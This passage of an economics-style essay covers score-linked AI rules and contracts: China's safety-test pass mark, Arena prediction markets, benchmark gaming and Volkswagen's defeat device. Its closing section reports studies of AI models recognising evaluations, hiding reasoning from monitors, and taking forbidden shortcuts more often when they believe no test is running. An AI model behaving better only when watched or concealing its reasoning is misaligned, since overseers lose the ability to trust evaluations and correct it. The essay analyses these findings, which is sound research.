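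Regulators often expect more than the written minimum. NetEase, which sells compliance services, recommended 5,000 to 10,000 questions and a refusal rate of at least 97%, according to Bit Wise. A Wall Street Journal report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024) gave a range of 20,000 to 70,000 questions.

### How often a service below 90% passes

Suppose that a model's true rate of safe answers, across all questions of the relevant kind, is p. In a random sample of n questions, the standard error of the measured rate is

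√(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 0.89 and n = 1,000 this is √(0.89 × 0.11/1,000) = 0.0099, or about one percentage point. A service one point below the mark therefore has a fair chance of passing:

| True rate | Chance of at least 900 safe answers in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

With 5,000 questions, a service at 89% would pass only about 1% of the time.

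The standard requires a pass in both the human and the software check. If the two samples were independent, a service at 89% would pass both about 3% of the time. But two samples of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 share about 500 questions on average, so the true chance is between 3% and 17% if the checkers make no mistakes.

Repeated attempts help the company much more. If it draws four independent samples and reports the best one, a service at 89% passes a single check 52% of the time. The company runs the test itself, so an outsider could hardly tell how many samples it drew.

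To be 95% confident that a service's true rate of safe answers is at least 90%, a regulator would have to require 916 safe answers in 1,000. That would protect the public better, but a service with a true rate of 92% would fail about 30% of the time.

The refusal tests are less precise because they need only 300 questions. A model that refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse passes the 95% mark about one time in ten, while one that refuses exactly 95% fails 43% of the time. A model that refuses 97% fails only about 2% of the time, so NetEase's advice is sensible even where the regulator applies the written mark.

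Errors in marking can matter more than the choice of questions. A public testing service that opened in Shanghai in September 2026 promises at least 95% accuracy in judging whether an answer breaks the rules, according to the Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市信息安全测评认证中心发布全国首个生成式人工智能安全测试公共服务平台* (2026). Suppose this means that it judges 95% of all answers correctly. If it is equally likely to misjudge safe and unsafe answers, a model with a true rate of 92% gets

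0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 8% = 87.8%,

and fails. But a marker that never flags a safe answer and misses 40% of unsafe ones is also about 95% accurate when the true rate is 88%. It would give that model 92.8%, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

### Questions that the company writes

The standard specifies the subjects of the test but not the questions, so two companies that both report 91% have taken different tests. This is like an inflation-linked bond whose issuer can choose the goods in the price index, as long as they include some food, clothing and fuel.

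The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 for each of the other 14. That makes 1,130 questions, and the company can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. Suppose a model answers safely 85% of the time on the first 17 risks and 97% of the time on the others. Its expected score is

870 extra questions on the 17 risks: (1,720 × 85% + 280 × 97%)/2,000 = 86.7%

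870 extra questions on the other 14: (850 × 85% + 1,150 × 97%)/2,000 = 91.9%.

The same model fails with one question bank and passes with the other. An average can also hide a complete failure on particular risks. A model could give an unsafe answer to all 50 questions on each of four risks and still score 90% on the whole bank.

Not all the other sources of design error favour the company. The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any filter, but users may see filtered answers, so the score may understate the safety of the finished service. However, Bit Wise pointed out that the tests use simple questions and answers and do not require anyone to try to trick the model. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite research in which small changes of wording switched leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. A company that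 used only the easier wording could pass comfortably with a model that fails when users phrase things differently.

### Training on the question bank

Section 5.1 of the standard suggests that companies build a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, use it to improve the model, and then test the model again. Section 5.1 and Appendix B use different names for their question banks, but the standard does not require the two banks to contain different questions. It also does not require companies to keep a held-out test set.

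Suppose a model gives safe answers to 80% of new questions, but training has taught it to answer every question in the improvement bank safely. If a share s of the assessment questions comes from that bank, the expected score is

s × 100% + (1 − s) × 80%.

The model reaches 90% when half the questions are familiar. If the two banks are identical, it scores 100%.

Monthly renewal is only a limited fix for this, because the standard sets no minimum number of new questions. A company that replaces 100 of its 2,000 questions leaves 95% of the bank unchanged, and the model in the example would still score 99%. Even a completely new bank does not help if the company trains the model on it before the test. Renewal is more useful for keeping the subjects up to date, and Bit Wise explained it as a way to reflect changes in censorship instructions.

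Training on such questions is not necessarily cheating, because a regulator that wants models to refuse certain political questions may be happy for companies to teach those refusals directly. The training raises both the score and the quality the regulator cares about, provided that the model also learns to handle questions it has not seen. A company's own score cannot show whether the model has learned this if the assessment reuses the training questions.

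Outsiders can write their own questions. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) describes a bank of 3,100 questions, in Chinese and English, based on the 31 risks in TC260-003. It also describes a version that uses common methods of tricking a model into breaking its rules. A company could train on these questions once they became public, but it could not choose them to suit its model.

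### What regulators gain from their own tests

A regulator can use private questions as a held-out test set and choose the mix of subjects, and it has no product to launch. The Guangzhou guide calls for test accounts with and without the company's moderation rules, so the regulator can measure the model and the filtered service separately.

These tests can be intrusive. An employee of a Hangzhou company told the Financial Times that a special team from the Cyberspace Administration had audited the company in its conference room, according to Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. When Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, there was no official information on what the regulators tested, but the lawyers expected content control to be the main concern.

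Keeping the regulator's test secret makes it harder to train for, but it also prevents a company from checking whether the sample was large enough or the marking consistent. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) recommends protecting the questions while making the procedures public. China publishes a detailed procedure for the companies' tests but not for the regulators'.

Repeated applications also weaken a private test. Bit Wise found that a company could retune its model several times until the regulator was satisfied, and each round can reveal some of what the regulator wants. Agencies now help companies prepare their chatbots for the official tests, according to Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. This help may make a chatbot more compliant in ordinary use, or it may only improve its test results.

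### The case for a written minimum

The Interim Measures impose fairly general duties, such as taking effective measures to make generated content more accurate and reliable. The numbers in TC260-003, and now in the standard, let a company work out how many questions to prepare and what score to aim for before it spends money on a launch. Small firms without large legal departments probably benefit most. *China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, 2025) cites people familiar with the government's thinking who say the authorities do not want to regulate so heavily that they stifle innovation. A 90% mark that companies test themselves against fits that aim.

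Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard. Their experience probably made it more practical, but they also had an interest in a pass mark that their own models could reach.

The 1,245 completed filings show that many services can get through the process, but not how demanding it is, because the regulator publishes only successes. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) treats the numerical thresholds as a sign that regulators are willing to impose safety standards based on what models can do. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

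### Computing power and accuracy in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has no comparable pass mark. For general-purpose models, its main reference value is the amount of computation used in training. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer then has extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reducing serious risks, but can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

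A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would be just above. A developer can calculate this before training begins, and nobody has to agree on a set of questions. But computation measures what went into a model, not what the model can do. A more efficient training method can produce a more dangerous model with less computation, so the basis can grow even though the threshold stays the same.

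The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and AI benchmark results are among the criteria it considers. A Chinese company wants a high safety score so it can launch, while a European developer that wants to avoid extra duties has a reason to prefer low capability scores. A model that could recognise a test might get either result while behaving differently in ordinary use.

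The Act also requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy. Developers must state how accurate their systems are and how they measured this, but the Act sets no minimum. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) notes that the Act does not prescribe a particular AI benchmark either. These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

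Levy and Perl argue that no major set of AI rules defines acceptable risk as a number. China's 90% pass mark is a partial exception, but it limits the share of unsafe answers to a company's own test questions, not harm to users. They propose that a public authority set an acceptable probability of failure for a defined range of inputs. Statistical tests would then be used to estimate an upper bound on the system's true failure rate. They demonstrate the method on an automatic braking system. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, because someone would first have to define the range of things people might type.

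## Prediction contracts settled on the Arena leaderboard

People can also bet directly on AI scores through the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. They buy contracts that pay $1 if a named company or model ranks first on the Arena leaderboard at a stated hour, and nothing otherwise. A price of 70 cents therefore implies a chance of about 70%. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks AI models by its website visitors' votes.

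Polymarket's contract on the leading AI company at the end of August 2025 reached $7.5 million in trading volume, according to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*. Polymarket's 2026 contract, *Which company has top AI model end of June?*, had a volume of $1.4 million some weeks before it settled. Volume counts a share every time it changes hands, so it overstates the money at risk. It can also be concentrated in unlikely outcomes. In the June contract, traders had exchanged $412,801 of shares on the Chinese company Z.ai winning, which had a 1% chance, and $29,349 of shares on the favourite, Anthropic.

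### How votes become a rating

An Arena user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the company turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. If two models have ratings A and B, the chance that a voter prefers the first is

1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

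Arena chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes. If model X beats Y in 60% of votes, and Y beats Z in 60%, each gap is 400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4), or about 70.4 points. X is therefore about 141 points above Z and should beat it in 69% of votes, even if no vote has compared the two directly.

The gaps at the top are usually much smaller. A model with a five-point lead wins only 50.7% of votes against its closest rival. Arena describes models within five points of each other as statistically indistinguishable, but a contract still pays $1 on one and nothing on the other.

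Voters tend to prefer long answers with plenty of formatting. Arena therefore offers an adjustment called style control to separate style from substance. It adds the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and lists to the statistical model. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports one version of this analysis, with a coefficient of 0.238 for length and 0.029 for headings.

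Suppose a model wins 57% of votes against a rival, which puts it 49 points ahead. If it wins only because its answers are longer, style control gives the two models equal scores.

### Reading the settlement terms

The August 2025 contract paid on the company whose model had the highest score at noon Eastern Time on 31 August, with style control off. Polymarket also sells contracts with style control on, which Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* describes as the leaderboard's default setting. A trader who correctly predicted the top company on the default leaderboard could therefore still lose money on the August contract.

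The rules for ties vary even more. In Accrue's *Which companies have a #1 AI model this year?*, a tie for first place was enough for a company to win. Kalshi's rules in Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* and Kalshi's *TOPAI* use a ranking called Rank (UB), which places one model below another only if their confidence intervals do not overlap. Several models can therefore share first place without having equal scores. If Google and OpenAI tied for first, the contracts would pay as follows:

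| Contract | What counts as a tie | Who wins |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, leading company on 31 August 2025 | Equal scores | Google, by alphabetical order |
| Polymarket, companies that lead by the end of 2025 | Equal scores | Both |
| Kalshi, leading model | Equal Rank (UB) | The model with the higher score, then more votes, then the earlier release |
| Kalshi, leading company | Equal Rank (UB) | Neither |

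Arena can change the chance of a tie even when the models stay the same. In July 2025 it began giving more weight to votes on models that appear less often. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, this widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. The US broker Robinhood sold a contract, *Best AI at the end of 2025*, that paid nobody if two models tied under Rank (UB). The contract was exempt from an amendment of April 2025, so some traders had probably bought it before Arena's change made a total loss more likely.

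Arena later replaced shared ranks with a unique rank for each model, and it now shows uncertainty separately as the range of ranks a model could plausibly have. But Robinhood's *Top AI this week* contract for 23 May 2026 still referred to Rank (UB). Anyone settling it would have to decide whether that meant the best rank in the range or the new unique rank.

If Arena's website is down at noon, Polymarket waits and uses the first reading after it returns. If the site had closed permanently, the August 2025 contract would have used "another resolution source", which it did not name. In that case, Polymarket's 2026 contract, *Best AI model on August 31?*, instead pays holders of "Other", the outcome that otherwise covers models missing from the contract's list. This fallback is as mechanical as the US Treasury's rule for a missing CPI, but it does not depend on any model's quality. A share in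 "Other" cost about one cent and was partly a bet that Arena would shut down.

Kalshi keeps the right to decide payouts itself if it cannot determine a result. Like the US Treasury, it ignores revisions made after the contract expires.

A list of outcomes can also leave out the winner. Kalshi sells nine contracts on which company will lead the coding table of LiveBench, another AI benchmark, on 31 December 2026. Even someone who owns all nine gets nothing if an unlisted company wins. In August, Abacus.AI was fifth on that table but had no contract, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). A panel of eight forecasters put the chance of an unlisted winner at 9.5%.

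### Google's win in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Within about a week its strongest version led the Arena leaderboard, according to CSET's *Worth Knowing*, and it also led the composite index from Artificial Analysis. But Polymarket's contract settled on 31 August with style control off and paid out on Google. Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* shows that the contract's OpenAI shares became worthless.

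The different style settings are a likely reason, if CSET used the default table. But the readings are about two weeks apart, so new votes could also have changed the order.

### Traders with private information

Staff at AI companies can know things that other traders don't, such as when a model will come out. They may also know how it scored, because Arena privately gives developers the results of tests on unreleased models. An employee who has seen a record score could buy contracts on the company before the model appears on the leaderboard.

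OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to an early 2026 WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not say which contracts the employee had traded. Drew found in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that four accounts had made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 two days before that deadline. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the traders had inside knowledge.

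Neither case shows insider trading on an Arena contract. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* points out that prediction markets have courted traders with inside information because their bets make prices more accurate. Such bets may help people who only read the prices, but they cost the traders on the other side money.

### Choosing the best of 27 variants

A company can also influence the result itself. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million Arena votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 battles (Arena's paired comparisons) and used the models' answers about their own identity to identify the developers of anonymous models. Meta had tested 27 private variants in the run-up to Llama 4, and Google had tested ten. Developers did not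 have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release.

Choosing the highest score raises the expected result even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of 27 errors has an expected value of about 2.0 standard errors above zero.

For a model that wins half its battles, the standard error of its win rate after n votes is 0.5/√n. Near 50%, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about seven rating points, so the standard error of the rating is roughly 347/√n, ignoring uncertainty in its opponents' ratings.

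| Votes for each variant | Standard error | Expected excess for the best of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 22 points |
| 3,000 | 6 points | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 3.5 points | 7 points |

All these figures are larger than the five-point gap within which Arena can't tell two models apart. Singh and colleagues' own simulation is less helpful, because they put the gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The formula above gives about 14, so Arena's figure is much more plausible than 100.

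Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model to Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the 17-point gap was ordinary noise. Arena was right, since the standard error of the difference was about 15 points. But a developer who can choose the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from that noise.

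Arena's better argument was that new votes remove the bias. If a variant wins the selection after 3,000 votes and then receives 3,000 new ones, its expected excess falls from 13 points to about 6. But a contract that settles at noon on a fixed day does so whether or not those votes have come in, and later corrections do not reverse the payment.

Real variants usually differ in quality. Suppose their true Arena ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points and each has 3,000 votes. The best measured score among 27 variants is expected to be about 24 points above average, with 17 points coming from a higher true rating and 7 from luck. Arena told its critics that helping developers find their best models is good. But the 17 points only mean that Arena's voters prefer the chosen variant, which may be no better at other work.

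### Training for Arena's voters

Developers can also train on the questions Arena users ask. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with publicly available weights received a combined 29.7%.

To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, each with a different share of Arena data in its training mix. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena questions, using a language model as the judge. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

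| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on Arena questions | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but general knowledge did not improve. Arena objected that the experiment used a fixed set of questions and no human voters, so it can't show how far the model would have climbed on the live leaderboard. The experiment is still good evidence that a developer can improve a model for Arena's kind of question without improving it elsewhere.

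In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place on Arena. Meta released a different version to the public. When LMArena adjusted for style, sentiment and emoji, the experimental version fell in the ranking, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Second place would not have won a contract on which company led the leaderboard, but the same tactic could have decided one if the top score had been slightly lower.

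Voting is free, so traders might try to vote for the models they have bet on. A model with a 50% win rate needs about 44 extra wins to gain five points if it has 3,000 votes, and about 440 if it has 30,000. The trader would first have to recognise the anonymous model, and Arena discards votes from conversations in which users try to identify one. In September 2025 it also began removing the votes of users with statistically abnormal patterns.

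### Arena's rules after the criticism

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. They also recommended that it retire commercial and open models at equal rates, choose the pairs of models that would reduce uncertainty fastest, and list every model it retired. They found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

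Arena denied favouring large companies, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several variants if there was capacity. Both sides had something at stake. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and in September 2025 LMArena started selling evaluations to AI developers, including those it ranks.

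Arena adopted some of the recommendations. Since September 2025 it has marked a score as "preliminary" if the model was previously tested anonymously and does not yet have enough post-release votes. It also keeps a public list of retired models. The April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* addresses the problem with Llama 4 by requiring a developer that wants a score before public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

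The policy still allows developers to test several variants privately and withdraw them, so it does not prevent selection. The new label also does little to protect traders, because Polymarket's August 2026 contract does not exclude preliminary scores, so they can decide the payment. The contract does exclude models with scores from AutoEval, Arena's system for replacing human votes with an AI model's predictions.

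Arena also changes its data in ways that affect every model. In May 2026 it began counting votes from a new kind of battle and said it would gradually add older votes from such battles, back to March, over the following month. The outcome of a contract that settled during that month could have depended on which older votes Arena had already added.

### First place and the best model

Traders who have read the terms face little basis risk if they only want to bet on the leaderboard. They can lose money, but the contract pays on the number they tried to predict. Basis risk is much larger for someone who uses the contract to protect a business.

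Suppose a company has built its product on OpenAI's models and expects to lose £100,000 if Google's models become better for its customers. It could buy contracts that pay £100,000 if Google leads Arena. In August 2025 it would have received the £100,000 even if its customers still preferred GPT-5. In another month, Google's model might become better for the company's customers without leading Arena, and the company would lose both its customers and the price of the contracts.

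Arena's questions come from whoever visits the site. Singh and colleagues noted a 12,000-character limit, which excludes many long documents, and a user base that leans towards software developers. A sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The mix of questions also changes over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian can climb the leaderboard because more Russian speakers visit.

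These limits aren't clear from the contracts' names. 吳 (2026) reported in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* that Polymarket traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best AI model at the end of October, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1%. Yet OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was only one point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on that month's version of the Intelligence Index. If the contract used Arena, as Polymarket's earlier ones did, traders were forecasting which company's answers Arena's visitors would prefer, and their odds gave a buyer little reason to rule out OpenAI.

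## Why a test score behaves differently from a price index once money depends on it

The minimum-variance hedge ratio, ρσL/σI, is useful only if a holder's costs and the index continue to move together as they did before anyone signed the contract. This is usually a fair assumption for a price index. A pension fund that doubles its holding of index-linked gilts doubles the payments it receives without changing the price of bread. The fund chooses h but has no influence over I. Where statisticians are independent, the government that owes the money cannot lawfully lower I either.

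A developer whose pay depends on a test score can change the index I by training for the test, which is legal unless a contract or competition rule forbids it. The more each point is worth, the more such training pays. The contract may therefore alter the relationship between score and usefulness seen in earlier data. This means the basis on a score-linked payment can depend on the payment itself, unlike the basis on an inflation-linked bond.

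### How much gaming a payment buys

Suppose that a developer can raise its score by improving the system, which adds q points, or by gaming the test, which adds g points. The gain in the score is

q + g + noise,

where the noise averages zero. Both kinds of work get harder the further they go, so let quality cost (c/2)q² and gaming cost (k/2)g². If the buyer pays w per point, the developer's expected profit is

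w(q + g) − (c/2)q² − (k/2)g².

The next point of quality costs cq and the next point of gaming costs kg. The developer does more of each until that cost reaches w, so

q = w/c and g = w/k.

The real share of the expected gain is q/(q + g), which simplifies to k/(k + c). The buyer also pays w for each of the g points that brought no improvement, an overpayment of

w × g = w²/k.

Take the firm that pays £50,000 a point for a model to maintain its payroll system, and suppose that c is £6,250 and k is £25,000:

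| Payment per point | Points from quality | Points from gaming | Total payment | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £25,000 | 4 | 1 | £125,000 | £25,000 |
| £50,000 | 8 | 2 | £500,000 | £100,000 |
| £100,000 | 16 | 4 | £2,000,000 | £400,000 |

Doubling the payment per point quadruples the overpayment, because the developer games twice as many points and the buyer pays twice as much for each. The real share stays at 80%.

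How much a buyer overpays also depends on the developer's other customers, because the developer trains one model and sells it to all of them. Suppose ten firms each pay £5,000 a point. The developer earns £50,000 a point and adds two points by gaming the test, so each firm overpays £10,000. If ten more firms sign the same contract, the developer adds four points and each firm overpays £20,000, although the first ten firms' contracts haven't changed. Publicity also encourages gaming if a high score brings in sales. A small buyer's contract may hardly affect the score, just as a small bondholder's purchase doesn't affect the CPI, but the buyer still overpays when the developer games the test to earn more from others.

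If the firm knew the amount of gaming, it would face little risk, because it could take £100,000 off the price. But the firm doesn't know k, and the developer may not either. If k could be anywhere from £12,500 to £50,000, the overpayment could be anywhere from £200,000 at the lowest k to £50,000 at the highest. The firm can't work out the amount of gaming from a single result, because if the noise has a standard deviation of two points, two gamed points look much like luck.

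### Paying less for a distorted measure

In a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law now usually refers to the broader claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the model, how much the score worsens as a measure depends on k. If gaming is very expensive, the score remains a good guide even when a lot of money depends on it.

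The model also gives the best payment per point. Let v be the value to the buyer of one real point, and suppose that the parties can use a fixed fee to divide the gains between them. Their combined gain is

vq − (c/2)q² − (k/2)g².

Substituting q = w/c and g = w/k and setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = v × k/(k + c).

The buyer should therefore pay the value of a real point multiplied by the real share. If a real point is worth £50,000 to the payroll firm, the best rate is £40,000. The combined gain rises from £150,000 to £160,000 because the developer spends less on gaming. If gaming is almost free, the best rate is close to zero and the parties should agree a fixed price. George Baker showed more generally in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) that incentives should be weaker when the actions that raise the measure are a poor match for those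 that create value.

So far gaming has cost money without making the system worse. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who split their effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can be better than any bonus in such cases.

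Engineers and processors that a developer uses for gaming are likewise not available for real improvement. Adding a cost of m × q × g to the model represents this competition. As long as ck is greater than m², the developer chooses

q = w(k − m)/(ck − m²) and g = w(c − m)/(ck − m²).

If m is greater than k, a higher payment lowers quality. Suppose c is still £6,250, but gaming is much cheaper, with k at £2,500 and m at £3,000. A payment of £50,000 a point then raises the score by about 21 points and lowers quality by nearly four. Quality, q, is measured from the level the developer would have chosen without the contract.

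*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) studies a similar problem in prediction formulas, such as those a lender might use to judge applicants. A statistician fits the formula to honest data, and people then alter their data to get a more favorable prediction. If the cost of altering data is quadratic, the bias is proportional to the sum of the formula's squared slopes. The payment per point in an AI contract is such a slope, so with a single score the bias has the same form as w²/k.

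They also found that standard cross-validation, which tests a formula on data held back from the fitting, fails to detect the bias, since the held-back data are as free of manipulation as the rest. A buyer who checks how well past scores predicted usefulness would make the same mistake, because those scores come from before the contract gave anyone a reason to game them. A statistician who knows what manipulation costs can correct the formula in advance, in some cases just by lowering its constant term. That is equivalent to the payroll firm taking £100,000 off the price, and it again requires knowing k.

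### Cars that did better in the laboratory

The European Union's limits on carbon dioxide from new cars are a closer precedent for tying money to AI evaluation scores than inflation-linked bonds are, because a carmaker designs the product being tested. Since 2009, EU law has set a binding target for the average emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. The fine is now €95 per car for each gram per kilometre above the target, so a company that sells a million cars and exceeds its target by one gram per kilometre owes €95 million.

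Until 2017, the reference value came from a laboratory test in which a car ran on rollers for about 20 minutes at an average speed of 34 km/h. Carmakers could legally prepare for the test, such as by starting with a fully charged battery, and could declare a figure up to 4% below the one they measured. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official figures with fuel records from more than a million cars in *From Laboratory to Road: A 2018 Update*. Real emissions exceeded the official ones by about 8% for cars sold in 2001 and 39% for cars sold in 2017.

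Official average emissions fell from about 170 to 119 grams per kilometre over those years. Adding the two gaps gives

2001: 170 × 1.08 = 184 grams on the road

2017: 119 × 1.39 = 165 grams on the road.

The official figure fell by 51 grams but emissions on the road fell by only about 18, so roughly 36% of the official reduction was real. In the model, this would mean k was a little over half of c. But not all of the growing gap came from gaming. For instance, the air conditioning was off during the laboratory cycle, and more drivers had it by 2017.

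Volkswagen broke the law by installing software in its diesel cars that ran the full controls on nitrogen oxides only during official tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015 that the software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. A longer laboratory test might not have exposed it, but researchers at West Virginia University had found the excess emissions in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment.

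A new laboratory cycle replaced the old one for new types of car in September 2017 and for nearly all new cars a year later. It lasts 30 minutes and includes faster driving. New cars since 2021 have carried a device that records their fuel use. In its first report on these data, in 2024, the European Commission found that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted about 20% more than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids, which can run on petrol or mains electricity, emitted 3.5 times their official figures.

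The campaign group Transport & Environment (2025) put the ratio for plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 at nearly five. It reported that the official method assumed electric driving for 84% of the distance, while the actual share was 27%. This is design error, since the carmakers did not choose the assumption, but it still rewards them for selling heavy hybrids that owners seldom charge. The EU has used the on-board data to lower the assumed share in steps from 2025, but the fines still depend on the laboratory figure.

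### When the model recognises the test

An AI model may recognise a test without anyone intending it to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software for that purpose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in December 2026 that in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. Ifeng Tech's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), which gives this figure, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

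The 96% figure comes from a single test and shows only that the question came up, not that the model answered it correctly or behaved differently as a result. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is mainly about monitoring, which means using other software to catch an AI agent before it does harm. It doesn't estimate how much test recognition changes a score used in a contract.

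The monitoring results still matter here because evaluators often look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes a test. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. A model with this ability could presumably also consider whether it was in a test without writing that down. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but only when the researchers told them to, and AISI has no figures for ordinary use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than expected.

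Anthropic examines its models' internal activity as well as their text. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the results. In 43% of automated audits of Mythos 5.2, internal activity linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

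Experimental results differ on the direction. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, reports that when researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content in the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that its ordinary test results overstated how well it behaves.

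OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite pattern. It compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The tests presented the models with warnings, restrictions or obstacles in the middle of long tasks. All six models had lower success rates in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose moved its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong purpose moved it in the other. A buyer therefore cannot correct for test recognition just by deducting a few points.

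*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports a clearer effect from adding a single sentence. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in 7% when the instructions began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the rate for Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

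How much such an effect distorts a score depends on what the model believes in ordinary use. Let T be the share of test runs in which a model believes it is in a test, and D the share of real tasks in which it believes the same. If it cheats at a rate of b₁ when it believes this and b₀ when it does not, cheating in real use exceeds cheating in tests by

(T − D)(b₀ − b₁).

Suppose the model takes 90% of tests for tests (T), and cheats on 7% of the tasks it takes for tests and 34% of those it takes for real. If it also takes 10% of real tasks for tests, the test score understates its cheating on real tasks by about 22 percentage points. If it takes 85% of them for tests, the error is only about one point, because the model cheats at nearly the same rate on tests and real tasks.

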